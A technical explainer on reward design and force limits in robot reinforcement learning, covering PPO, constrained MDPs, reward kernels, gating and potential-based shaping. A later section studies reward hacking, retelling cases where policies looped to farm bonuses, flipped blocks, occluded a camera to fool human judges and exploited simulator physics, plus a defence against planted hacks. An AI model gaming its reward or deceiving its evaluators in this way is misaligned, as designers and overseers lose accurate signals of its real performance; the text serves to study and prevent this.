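# Reward shaping and hard constraints in robot learning

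## How a robot policy is trained, and where hard limits enter

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries actions, a scoring rule assigns a number to each result, and a training algorithm changes the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Roboticists use it for tasks whose physics is hard to write down in full, such as walking, grasping and fitting parts together. Training produces a policy, a function (usually a neural network) that maps what the robot senses to what it does next.

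Engineers steer training mostly through the scoring rule. Reward shaping adds terms to this rule that guide learning towards a goal the policy would rarely reach by chance. A maximum contact force is a hard constraint, meaning that the robot must not exceed it even to perform the task better. Yet engineers commonly combine everything, including such limits, into one weighted sum of rewards and penalties, where a large enough gain on one term can offset a loss on another.

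Suppose a robot arm has to push a peg into a hole quickly while keeping the contact force below 20 newtons (N), about the weight of two litres of water. Brown, Hollinger and Lee (2026) studied nearly this task in *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty*. They counted the peg as broken, and the attempt as failed, once the force passed a threshold of 10 N in most of their simulations and 20 N on the real arm.

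### From reward to policy

The state is the true physical situation at one moment: where the arm, peg and hole are, how fast they move and what forces act on them. A real robot never has all of this information. It has an observation, which in the work of Brown and colleagues consists of noisy estimates of the hole's relative position and orientation, the velocity of the gripper and the force on it. The action is the command the policy issues in response, typically a small shift in the gripper's target position. A simpler, faster controller turns that target into motor torques. In *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a study of peg insertion, the policy on the real arm issues 15 targets a second and the controller runs at 1,000 cycles a second.

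After each action, the policy receives a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. Brown and colleagues end each episode after 150 steps, which is ten seconds at 15 steps a second, or as soon as the peg breaks.

What training tries to raise is the return, the sum of rewards over the episode with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (gamma) per step:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

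If γ is 0.99, for example, a bonus for full insertion is worth 64% of its undiscounted value if it arrives after three seconds and 40% if it arrives after six. Discounting therefore favours a fast insertion even without a reward term for speed. Because the starting position, the noise and the policy's choices vary, training aims to maximise the expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

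Most of the robot work here uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced. PPO is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it directly adjusts the network's parameters to make good actions more probable. During training, the policy outputs a probability distribution, usually a bell curve around a preferred command, and the program draws an action from it at random. This randomness allows the policy to find actions that work better than the one it currently prefers.

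1. Many simulated copies of the robot run the current policy and record what happened. Brown and colleagues ran 256 copies for 150 steps each, so every update drew on 38,400 steps.
2. A second network, the critic, estimates the return to be expected from each state. The difference between what followed an action and what the critic predicted is the action's advantage. If the critic puts a state at 5.0, the action earns 0.2 and the next state is worth 5.3, the advantage over that one step is 0.2 + 0.99 × 5.3 − 5.0, or about 0.45. In practice PPO blends such differences over many steps.
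3. The algorithm raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Then the simulated copies start again with the new policy.

The refinement that made PPO popular is in the third step. The algorithm computes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. Without such a limit, repeated updates on the same data can ruin a policy. Schulman and colleagues tested the algorithm with and without this limit, called clipping, on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that an untrained random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82. The unclipped version averaged −0.39, largely because it ended up far worse than random on one task.

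The critic is used only during training, so it can rely on information that the real robot will lack. Ma and colleagues give their critic the simulator's true state, including friction, while the policy receives only what sensors can provide.

Contact force is part of this training loop only where someone adds it. The advantage is computed from rewards, so if no reward term depends on force, an insertion at 60 N earns the same as one at 6 N. The reward that Ma and colleagues use has no force term, although their policy does sense force. In 45 real trials per policy with a deliberately wrong hole position, the force-sensing policy averaged a peak force of 2.65 N, against 3.08 N for a policy without that input. The gentler contact was a by-product of better alignment and does not guarantee that force will stay below any particular limit.

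### Why contact is hard to learn

Robot learning papers call a task contact-rich when its outcome depends on the forces between the robot and what it touches, as in insertion, pushing or walking. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more narrowly, requiring dynamic and sustained contact in which motion and force are closely coupled. This excludes throwing a ball and simple pick-and-place, while peg insertion meets both definitions.

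Most policies command positions, and the controller beneath acts roughly like a spring between the gripper and its target. In free air, the arm moves to the target. If a rigid surface is in the way, the arm stops but the controller keeps pushing. With a stiffness of 2,000 N per metre, a target 10 mm below the surface produces a steady 20 N. The same command would be harmless a centimetre higher, so the effect of an action changes abruptly on contact. Zhang and colleagues describe the governing equations as switching between free motion, impact, sticking and sliding.

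Impacts also happen on the order of milliseconds. *Impact-Robust Posture Optimization for Aerial Manipulation* (2026) models a rigid impact as a jump in velocity with no change in the robot's position. In *ReflexArc*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a withdrawal reflex on a humanoid robot covered in tactile patches. They compared a reflex wired straight to the motors with the same reflex delayed by 20 ms, the longest that a touch signal may wait for a policy running at 50 steps a second. The delay raised the contact impulse (force accumulated over time) from 0.1225 to 0.2632 newton-seconds, a factor of 2.15. A humanoid's limb differs from a peg, and the first force peak on the limb takes tens of milliseconds to arrive partly because a soft layer slows it down. Still, an insertion policy running at 15 steps a second leaves 67 ms between decisions, so a force peak can pass before the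 next one. Such a policy has to stay within the limit largely by controlling the peg's speed and angle before contact.

Friction affects how strongly the peg resists once it touches the rim, and nobody knows its exact value for a given pair of parts. At the start of every simulated episode, Ma and colleagues therefore draw new friction coefficients for the peg and hole and new values for the controller's stiffness, so that training covers a range of responses to the same correction.

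The robot also has to find useful contact in the first place. *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (2017) pointed out that the only path to the goal in an insertion task runs through the socket's opening, and random motion seldom passes through it. This problem was severe in older experiments with sparse rewards, which are given only for success. In *Learning Dense Rewards for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks* (2020), training with such a reward produced no success within the training budget on either peg-in-hole or USB insertion. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that PPO did not receive a single reward in a billion frames of a simulated task in which a robot had to grasp an object and put it on a shelf.

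Shaped rewards have since made insertion learnable, but contact is still a minority of the robot's training experience. Brown and colleagues start the gripper about 5 cm above the hole and reward every stage of progress, yet only 20% to 40% of the steps in their experiments involve contact. General-purpose novelty bonuses may not help. *ContactExplorer* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot hands, reports that these bonuses often encourage irrelevant motion in free space, and that force-based bonuses are unstable because the force signal is spiky.

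A force limit can make this worse. If touching the rim too hard ends the episode, a policy can avoid ending it by staying away from the rim. Brown and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a position-controlled policy with larger errors in the hole's location. Some training runs settled into over-cautious behaviour and performed poorly.

### What the designer may trade

In the peg task, speed is the performance goal, smooth motion is a preference, and the 20 N ceiling is a hard constraint. An engineer might accept slightly jerkier motion for a noticeably faster cycle. One way to tell a preference from a hard constraint is to ask whether more speed could make up for doing worse on it. An engineer can sensibly decide how many tenths of a second a smoother trajectory is worth, and a weighted sum is a reasonable way to express that tradeoff. But if the peg breaks above 20 N, no amount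 of time saved makes 25 N acceptable.

Published designs follow this division to varying degrees. Ma and colleagues subtract penalties from the reward for large actions and for abrupt changes between actions, both of which are preferences. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained walking robots with smooth action as a reward term and the limits on joint angle, speed and torque as constraints. They did this partly because those limits have physical units and are often already listed in the robot's description file.

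Inserting a peg faster makes it harder to keep contact force low. If the peg hits a rigid rim and stops, doubling its approach speed doubles the momentum to absorb. Success criteria often leave out force. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) counts a trial as geometrically successful when the peg reaches a depth of 30 mm and holds its final pose for five consecutive policy steps. A peg inserted with excessive force could pass that test, so force needs a separate check.

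A policy that presses harder on average may still break fewer pegs, because pegs break at peak force and the average is a poor guide to the peaks. In simulations by Brown and colleagues with a 10 N threshold, position-controlled policies pressed with 1.9 N on average and broke 1.6% of pegs. Policies that could also command force directly, trained with a method called MATCH, averaged 2.7 N and broke none in 500 trials. Brown and colleagues suspect that firm, steady contact helps the search for the hole. On the real robot, the position-controlled policies kept making and breaking contact.

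### The limit as a separate inequality

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a force limit can enter only through the reward. FORGE, an assembly method that *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) builds on, gives the policy the maximum allowed force as an input and penalises simulated force above it. The penalty is still added to the same total as the other reward terms.

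The standard alternative is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) credits to Altman (1999). It keeps a second number beside the reward. This number, the cost c, records how far or how often the robot breaks a limit. Write π for the policy and E for the average over the episodes it produces. The problem is then to

maximise J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

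subject to J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most the constraint level d. If there are several limits, each has its own cost and level, and the policy must satisfy all of them. *RBGA* (2026) applies this scheme to robot hands, with a reward that measures progress in handling the object and a cost that penalises unsafe behaviour during the interaction.

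For the peg, the cost can be 1 on each step where the force exceeds 20 N and 0 otherwise, so d is the discounted number of such steps that the designer tolerates per episode. Unlike a weighted sum, this constraint rules out any policy whose cost exceeds d, whatever its return. It also doesn't reward lowering the cost further once it is below d, so training doesn't favor pressing more softly than the task requires.

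This constraint does not guarantee that a violent insertion never happens, because J_C is an average over episodes and many clean insertions can offset one violent one. Setting d to zero would in theory fix this, but Kim and colleagues found a zero limit hard to satisfy when both the policy and its surroundings involve chance, so they used small positive values. Designers can also choose whether to constrain an average, a probability or every single step, and each choice gives a different guarantee. Each cost also normally needs its own critic, which, as *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, rules out off-the-shelf implementations.

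### Training in simulation

Zhang and colleagues divide the field into safe exploration, which reduces harm while the robot learns, and safe execution, which concerns the trained policy in use. Most of the policies discussed here learn in simulation, where a broken peg only requires a reset. Kim and colleagues say that safe exploration is unimportant in that setting. Policies are therefore usually judged by whether they keep the limit after training, even if they violated it many times while learning.

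The simulator's contact forces are approximations, and the forces recorded on a real robot depend on how it measures them. Brown and colleagues recorded a single break on the real arm in 100 trials of a position-controlled policy. They estimated force from joint torques a thousand times a second and smoothed it with a running average that gives each new sample a weight of 0.08. If the 20 N check used the smoothed signal, as their description suggests, a contact of 30 N lasting ten milliseconds would have registered as about 17 N. This may not matter much for a part that fails under sustained load, but it could for a brittle one.

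Teams that train on the physical robot have to limit force from the first attempt. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) does this for industrial connectors with a force limit that tightens on contact. When the experimenters commanded 20 N against a rigid stop, the measured force took 0.3 seconds on average to settle within 1 N of a 5 N target. An impact is much shorter than that, so the result shows how well the system limits sustained force, but not how high the force first peaks.

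## The parts of a reward for contact tasks, and how a policy exploits them

A reward for a contact task is usually a weighted sum of terms, r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, which the simulator computes at every control step. Each term measures something that tends to accompany success, such as a short distance to the hole or a smooth command. A policy can often increase a term without making progress on the task, and it exploits each type of term in a different way.

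A recent reward from space robotics contains nearly all the usual types of term. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation for a two-armed spacecraft that captures a tumbling piece of debris. The spacecraft crosses the last half metre to the debris, presses a flat disk against each of two opposite faces, and relies on friction to hold it and stop its rotation.

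The reward has twelve terms, grouped here into eight rows. The width sets how quickly a term falls off as its error grows, and the weights are rates per second.

| Term | What it measures | Width | Weight | When it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing distance | Separation minus the stand-off distance | 0.25 m | 5 | Always |
| Arm stillness | Arm joints against their rest pose | 0.3 rad | 5 | Far from the debris |
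| Pose tracking | Position and orientation of the disks | 0.3; 0.5 | 10 | Near |
| Centring | Offset of the disk from the middle of the face | 0.10 m | 2 | Near |
| Contact force | Pressing force, weighted by centring | 5 N | 5 | Near |
| Debris at rest | Linear and angular velocity of the debris | 0.02 m/s; 0.05 rad/s | 5 each | Near, with a centred grasp |
| Spacecraft at rest | Linear and angular velocity of the spacecraft | 0.1 m/s; 0.1 rad/s | 5 each | Near |
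| Smooth commands | Change in arm, thruster and torque commands | 5.0; 0.5; 0.5 | 3; 2; 2 | Always |

### Distance and progress

The simplest reward for approaching a goal is the negative distance to it, r = −k·d, where d is the distance and k is a weight. It gives the policy a signal from anywhere in the workspace, which a reward for success alone does not. But straight-line distance doesn't account for obstacles. A peg pressed against the rim 5 mm from the hole is closer to the goal than a peg lifted 20 mm for another try, so lifting the peg lowers the reward, and the policy may learn to leave it jammed.

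A reward that is always negative can also encourage a policy to fail early. Suppose the reward is −0.05 for each step the peg is misplaced, and the episode ends after 150 steps or when the peg breaks. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is about −3.9 for hovering until time runs out and −0.05 for breaking the peg on the first step. A policy that can't yet insert the peg therefore does better by breaking it, unless breakage has a large enough penalty of its own.

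A progress term rewards the robot for reducing its distance to the target, r = k(d_before − d_after). The reward is positive while the robot approaches and zero while it hovers. The term is reasonably safe as long as the robot loses as much reward by moving away as it gained by moving closer.

Sometimes the robot should stop before it reaches the object. The satellite policy's closing reward is exp(−(d − d*)²/0.25²), where d is the separation in metres and d* is the stand-off distance, about 0.45 m. It peaks at the stand-off distance and falls on both sides. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that a reward that kept rising as the gap shrank would encourage the spacecraft to drive into the debris. A flat reward for being inside some threshold would let the spacecraft stay anywhere within that threshold.

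That freedom to loiter can be useful. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, trained a four-legged robot with an arm on its back to bring its gripper to a target pose in simulated lunar gravity. Their distance term for the body rises as the robot walks closer and stays at 1 within a set distance. Inside that zone, the policy can put the body wherever suits the arm. Without the plateau, the term would reward moving the body on top of the target, where the arm can't reach it comfortably.

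### Exponential kernels and their width

Most terms in both rewards are exponential kernels. A kernel turns an error e into a number between 0 and 1, either as exp(−e/σ) or, in the squared or Gaussian form, as exp(−e²/σ²). The width σ is the error at which the value falls to 37% of its maximum. Because the value is bounded, a huge error cannot outweigh the other terms, as it can with a plain distance penalty.

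The difficulty is choosing σ. With the unsquared form, a width of 1 m and one of 5 cm give these rewards:

| Error | σ = 1 m | σ = 0.05 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 0.08 | 0.0000000000000000000002 |
| 50 cm | 0.61 | 0.00005 |
| 10 cm | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 2 cm | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The wide kernel rewards a robot for walking closer even from 2.5 m away. But reducing the error from 10 cm to 2 cm raises the reward by only 0.08, which the other terms can easily outweigh. The narrow kernel adds 0.53 for the same improvement, but almost nothing over the first two metres of the approach. In the lunar task, the targets lie up to 2.5 m from the robot and the error shrinks by roughly three orders of magnitude over a successful episode, so no single width works over the whole range.

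In the lunar study, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues reduce the width σ in steps as the error falls, which keeps the reward's slope usable both far from the target and close to it. However, each reduction also lowers the reward at the error where it happens. If σ shrinks from 1 m to 0.25 m as the error passes 50 cm (illustrative values), the reward drops from 0.61 to 0.14, and the robot must get within 12.5 cm of the target before the reward exceeds 0.61 again. A policy could settle just outside such a step. The trained policy evidently got past any steps in its own schedule, since its mean position error was 3.22 cm, but a designer who copies the idea should rescale the reward on each side of a step so that the values match where σ changes.

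The satellite reward uses fixed widths, some of them very narrow for the task. At the start of an evaluation episode, the debris tumbles at 0.24 radians per second on average. With a Gaussian width of 0.05, the term for stopping that rotation is worth about one ten-billionth of its maximum, so it offers no guidance until the tumble has slowed to about 0.1 radians per second. The training schedule probably makes up for this. Training begins with stationary debris at the stand-off distance, and both the tumbling rate and the starting distance increase gradually over the first 70% of training. The policy therefore practises early on in the region where the Gaussian has a slope. Separate constraints on the debris's motion also push towards rest once there is contact.

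The choice between squared and unsquared forms matters most near zero error, because the squared form is a Gaussian, which is flat at its peak. With a width of 0.3 m, an error of 1 cm reduces the reward by 0.1% in the squared form and by 3.3% in the unsquared form. The satellite reward uses the unsquared form for pose tracking, where the disks have to sit accurately on the faces, and the squared form for nearly everything else.

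Designers also have to decide how to combine kernels. The satellite reward adds its position and orientation scores, so a policy can collect half the available tracking reward with the disk in the right place at the wrong angle. The lunar reward multiplies them, which rules out a high score when either factor is near zero. Improving one factor at the expense of the other can still raise the reward, so Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they argue that it never does. For example, if one factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the other falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the product rises from 0.25 to 0.36. Multiplying also weakens the signal early in training, because improving the angle barely raises the reward while the position score is still tiny.

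### Contact terms and gates

A contact term rewards touching or pressing, which the robot must do before it can do anything else. If the term grows in proportion to force, the policy earns more by pressing harder without end. The satellite reward therefore uses a function that levels off. For each arm, the term is

tanh(f/5) × exp(−e²/0.10²)

where f is the pressing force in newtons and e the distance in metres between the contact point and the centre of the face. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises almost linearly at first and then flattens towards 1.

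This term levels off gradually, giving 0.76 at 5 N, 0.96 at 10 N and 0.999 at 20 N. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues describe it as saturating at 5 N, with no further reward for pressing harder, but nearly a quarter of the reward lies above that force. The trained policy settled at about 11 N, where the term gives 0.98. The target pose for each disk also contributes to this force, because it lies 5 mm inside the face and the arm can only approach it by pressing. Above 11 N, the contact term adds hardly any reward for pressing harder but doesn't penalize it. A separate constraint sets the upper limit of 20 N.

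The second factor reduces the reward for contact far from the centre of a face. A disk on the corner of a tumbling cube can transmit force, and so earn reward, without being able to stop the cube rotating. The debris is a cube with 25 cm sides, so a corner is 17.7 cm from the centre of its face. The factor is 0.91 at 3 cm from the centre and 0.04 at the corner.

Some terms should count only at a certain stage of the task, so a gate multiplies them by a number between 0 and 1. The first gate in the satellite reward depends on distance. It is close to 0 when the spacecraft is far away, reaches 0.5 at 10 cm beyond the stand-off, and is about 0.97 at the stand-off. Most of the change happens over 18 cm, which gives the arms time to turn towards the moving face. The reward multiplies pose tracking by this gate and arm stillness by one minus the gate, so the arms earn reward for keeping still during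 the approach and for following the debris afterwards.

The second gate is the mean of the two arms' contact scores, and it multiplies the reward for bringing the debris to rest. Without it, a spacecraft that had touched nothing would receive that reward in full during early training episodes with stationary debris. Together, the gates require the spacecraft to close in before its arms can earn the tracking reward, and to press near the centre of the faces before it can earn the reward for stopping the rotation.

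The grasp gate can be partly open. Because it averages the scores of the two arms, one disk pressing firmly on the centre of a face opens it nearly halfway. In weightlessness, a one-sided push sends the debris drifting off, which lowers the velocity terms and probably discourages the policy from doing this. Multiplying the two scores would prevent one disk from opening the gate alone, but the policy would then get no credit for placing the first disk.

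To test the gates, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues retrained the policy with a plain sum of the same terms. Over 1,000 simulated trials, success fell from 99.5% to 92.1%, and propulsion effort rose from 0.045 to 0.727 metres per second of velocity change, a factor of 16. These runs kept a separate gate that holds the arms back at a distance, whatever the policy commands. Removing that gate as well reduced success to 54.6%. The paper reports no repeated training runs for these variants, so luck in training may partly explain the first drop in success, though it is much less likely to explain the change in propulsion effort.

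Walking robots also need contact terms, which can have a different weakness. The lunar reward includes a stability term based on a pyramid whose tip is the robot's centre of mass and whose base joins the feet on the ground. The robot is stable while the combined pull of gravity and its own acceleration points inside the pyramid. The standard measure is the margin to the nearest face, but which face is nearest changes abruptly as the feet lift and land. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore reward the average margin over all faces and use the smallest margin for evaluation. The average is smoother to learn from, but it can rise while the smallest margin shrinks, bringing the robot closer to tipping over on that side.

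### Regularizers

Regularizers discourage unwanted behaviour such as jerky commands or high power use, usually through a penalty −λψ, where ψ is the quantity to be reduced and λ is its weight. Standing still minimises most of these quantities, so the robot barely moves if λ is too large.

Both of these papers instead use a bounded reward, exp(−ψ/μ) or its squared version, which is highest when the unwanted quantity ψ is zero. The constant μ has to match the values of ψ that occur in practice. The lunar reward sets μ to half the nominal peak power of each group of motors, so that ordinary movements fall on the sloping part of the curve. It also averages its smoothness term over joints, because a sum would give the robot's twelve leg joints twice the weight of its six arm joints.

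With bounded rewards, a policy also receives reward for doing nothing. At the farthest starting distance, an idle satellite policy receives 5 per second for still arms, 7 for smooth commands and 0.1 for closeness, or about 12 in all. A completed capture yields roughly 60 per second, so the policy still has a clear incentive to act, but the designer has to check this ratio again whenever the weights change.

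The reason for avoiding penalties here is how both papers enforce limits. When the robot breaks a limit, their training method multiplies the reward by 1 − δ, where δ is a termination probability that grows with the size of the violation. In the lunar study, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues show that this shrinks penalties along with the rest of the reward. With δ = 0.5, a power penalty of 0.4 counts as only 0.2, and high power often accompanies the violations that raise δ.

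If breaking the limit halves the total reward, a violation raises the reward whenever the total is negative. With a task reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.4, the total is 0.6, and a violation lowers it to 0.3. With a task reward of 0.1 and the same penalty, the total is −0.3, and a violation raises it to −0.15. The problem is therefore most serious early in training, when the policy gets little task reward. If every term is non-negative, a violation cannot raise the reward.

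### Success bonuses

A success bonus is a fixed reward for finishing. It rewards the goal more directly than any distance or smoothness term, but its size has to be set relative to the other terms. Suppose a peg hovering just above the hole earns 0.9 per step from a distance kernel, and a successful insertion ends the episode. With 100 steps left and γ = 0.99, hovering earns a discounted return of about 57. If the bonus is less than that, the policy earns more by hovering until the episode runs out than by inserting the peg.

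One remedy is to keep the episode running and reward the finished state at every step, as the satellite reward does. It has no completion bonus. Every episode lasts 30 seconds unless there is a collision, and the policy keeps receiving reward while it holds the debris at rest. Success is tested separately, and requires the debris to stay below set speeds for the whole final second with both disks in contact.

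Bonuses for intermediate steps fail if the robot can collect them repeatedly. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of unexpected machine behaviour, retells the best-known example, which comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. A policy trained on the game steered the boat in circles in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting three targets that kept reappearing. On average it scored 20% more than human players without finishing the race. A peg-in-hole reward that gives a bonus each time the peg makes contact with the rim has the same defect if the robot can lift the peg off and touch the rim again.

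### Shaping that a policy cannot farm

A policy can exploit a progress term in the same way when the term counts only gains. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, earning reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal. Dharna and colleagues describe the same pattern in a StarCraft II benchmark, where the reward counted damage to enemy shields but not their recovery. The trained units let the shields regrow in order to damage them again.

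Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added terms are free of this defect. They assign every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which a designer might set higher for states closer to the goal. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

According to the theorem, adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any choice of Φ. Conversely, if an added term does not have this form, in some tasks it changes which policy is best.

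A loop of three states shows why. Let A be far from the goal, B nearer and C nearest, with potentials 0, 5 and 8, and let the robot go round from A to B to C and back to A. With γ = 0.99:

| Move | Paying for gains only | F | F discounted to the start of the lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 5 | 0.99 × 5 − 0 = 4.95 | 4.95 |
| B to C | 3 | 0.99 × 8 − 5 = 2.92 | 2.89 |
| C to A | 0 | 0.99 × 0 − 8 = −8 | −7.84 |
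| Whole lap | 8 | | 0 |

The one-sided term adds 8 to the reward, before discounting, for every lap the robot makes. With F, moving back to A subtracts exactly the reward gained on the approach.

The same cancellation happens on any path. In the discounted sum of F, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends. After T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and cannot change how the policies rank.

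Two details are easy to get wrong. First, when an episode ends, the remainder γᵀΦ(s_T) is left over, so a policy could gain reward by ending in a state with high potential. Setting the potential to zero in all end states prevents this. The second detail is the factor γ. An ordinary progress term, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), omits it, which gives the policy a small gain of 5 + 2.97 − 7.84 = 0.13 per lap on the loop above.

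By the theorem, shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even if the original reward is faulty. If that reward does not depend on force, the optimal policy still ignores force after shaping. A designer might try to discourage hard contact by setting the potential to minus the contact force. Going from 0 to 60 N would then incur a penalty of about 60, but letting go would return nearly all of it. The discounted total of the shaping terms would be the same as for a gentle insertion, so potential-based shaping cannot add a 20 N limit that the original reward lacks.

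The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the optimal policy. A good potential speeds up learning and a misleading one can slow it down, but neither changes which policy is optimal. Most of the kernels described above are not potential-based, because they give a reward at every step for being in a certain state. For example, the satellite's closing reward gives 5 per second for as long as the spacecraft waits at the stand-off. The policy moves on because a larger reward becomes available there.

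### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the term a precise meaning. They compare a proxy reward, which training uses, with a true reward, which captures what the designer wants. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if that set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

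where J is the expected return. In words, going from π to π′ looks like an improvement to the training algorithm and is a step backwards for the designer. The definition covers a missing force limit. If one policy inserts the peg in four seconds at 15 N and another in two seconds at 30 N, a reward without a force term prefers the second, although it breaks the peg.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that hackability is hard to avoid. If the set includes all policies that may choose their actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one of them is constant. Even if a pair is hackable, a particular training run may never reach the bad policy. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) therefore applies the same inequalities to a single policy update, which counts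 as hacking if it raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

When a robot policy exploits its reward, the reward often relies on a measurement that stands in for the goal. Opryshko and colleagues cite a block-stacking task from Popov and colleagues (2017) in which the reward depended on the height of the block's bottom face. Turning the block upside down raises that face by the height of the block, so the robot could earn reward by flipping the block instead of stacking it.

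When a human judge replaces the reward formula, a policy can exploit the limits of what the judge can see. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, people compared short video clips of a simulated robot hand, shown from a single camera, and chose the one in which the hand looked closer to grasping an object. The policy learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, which made the hand appear to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

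A rule that ends episodes can define more of the task than it appears to. Episodes with simulated humanoids usually end if the torso drops below a certain height. Batra and colleagues (2024) removed this rule when searching for as many different gaits as possible, sorted by how long each foot touched the ground. According to Dharna and colleagues, Batra's team had assumed that near-zero contact for both feet was impossible. But the humanoid immediately dropped to the floor and pushed itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air.

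The collection by Dharna and colleagues dates from 2026, but its robot cases are from 2024 or earlier. Newer evidence comes from hacks that researchers planted. Opryshko and colleagues modified three standard simulated robots so that each could earn a false bonus. A two-jointed arm got 50 points for keeping its tip in a small region for 15 consecutive frames. A four-legged robot got a bonus for combining high contact force with forward speed, to simulate a motion sensor that fails under heavy impacts. A running robot got a bonus for moving fast with its front low. An ordinary learning algorithm learned to collect the bonuses on all three robots at the expense of the real task.

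Their defence screens the experiences the policy learns from. When the reward for a new experience differs markedly from a learned model's prediction, the program briefly trains two copies of the policy, one with that experience and one without. It then scores both by its current estimate of return and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. Over ten training runs per task, this kept performance close to that of a policy trained on the true reward.

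The method needs some initial data free of reward hacking. Random movements were enough on the robots because they rarely triggered the planted bonuses. The method is much less suited to a limit that was missing from the reward from the start. If no reward in the initial data depends on force, the estimate of return cannot reflect that a hard insertion is worse than a gentle one, and the method will allow both.

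### A flawed reward or a flawed simulator

In all these cases the reward encouraged the wrong behavior. A policy can also get a high score from a sensible reward by doing something that would not be possible in the real world. Dharna and colleagues separate the two problems because they need different fixes. A flawed reward has to be replaced, while a flawed simulator needs better physics or rules that the designer had left unstated.

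The clearest contact examples come from a simulated game of hide-and-seek by Baker and colleagues (2020), in which one team had to find the other among movable boxes, ramps and walls. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and surf it across the floor, because the simulator let players apply a force to themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the game, so the seekers couldn't use it. Both teams exploited the simulator's physics, although winning was a reasonable thing to reward.

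A simulator that lets a ramp pass through a wall might also let a peg pass through the rim of a hole. Physics simulators commonly let solid bodies overlap slightly and push them apart with a computed force. A policy that tries millions of contacts has many chances to find an angle at which this fails. A high success rate in that simulator would not reveal the problem, and a force reading might not either, because it comes from the same contact model.

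Running the trained policy in a second simulator or on a real robot helps distinguish the two faults. If the policy flips the block because of a flaw in the reward, flipping it will earn just as much on a real table, and the blocks will still not be stacked. A ramp that passes through a wall in one simulator should be blocked by the wall in another, and the return should drop. The test is imperfect because returns also drop for harmless reasons, such as slightly wrong friction.

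Some cases can be classed as flaws in either the reward or the environment. In the StarCraft II benchmark, units learned to walk out of the area that the training program controlled, and the game's own software then took over and won the fight for them. The researchers repaired the environment by changing the boundary. Dharna and colleagues note that the same behaviour would have counted as a flaw in the reward if the researchers had penalised leaving the area instead. Dharna and colleagues list the gliding humanoid under environmental weaknesses, but it is also ambiguous, because sliding along on its hips breaks no law of physics and the problem was the missing rule against falling.

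Training on physical hardware removes simulator errors but leaves errors in the reward. Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary search to configure a real electronic circuit to produce a steady 25 kHz signal. As Dharna and colleagues recount, some of the circuits became radio receivers that amplified signals from nearby computers. The score checked the output over only two milliseconds, and the amplified signals were steady for that long. Similarly, a policy can exploit a force check that smooths away short impacts by making hard contact too briefly for the check to detect.

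Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues trained and tested the satellite policy only in simulation, with rigid bodies and a simplified friction model, and say they have not characterised how well the simulated contact matches reality. Their gates block several ways of earning reward without a proper grasp, but the gates do not test whether the grasp itself depends on how the simulator computes friction between a disk and a moving face, so that question is still open.

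## Fixed penalties as substitutes for limits

The simplest way to put a force limit into a reward is to subtract a fixed amount w, the penalty weight, for every control step on which the force is above the limit. Training then maximises

J(π) − w·J_C(π)

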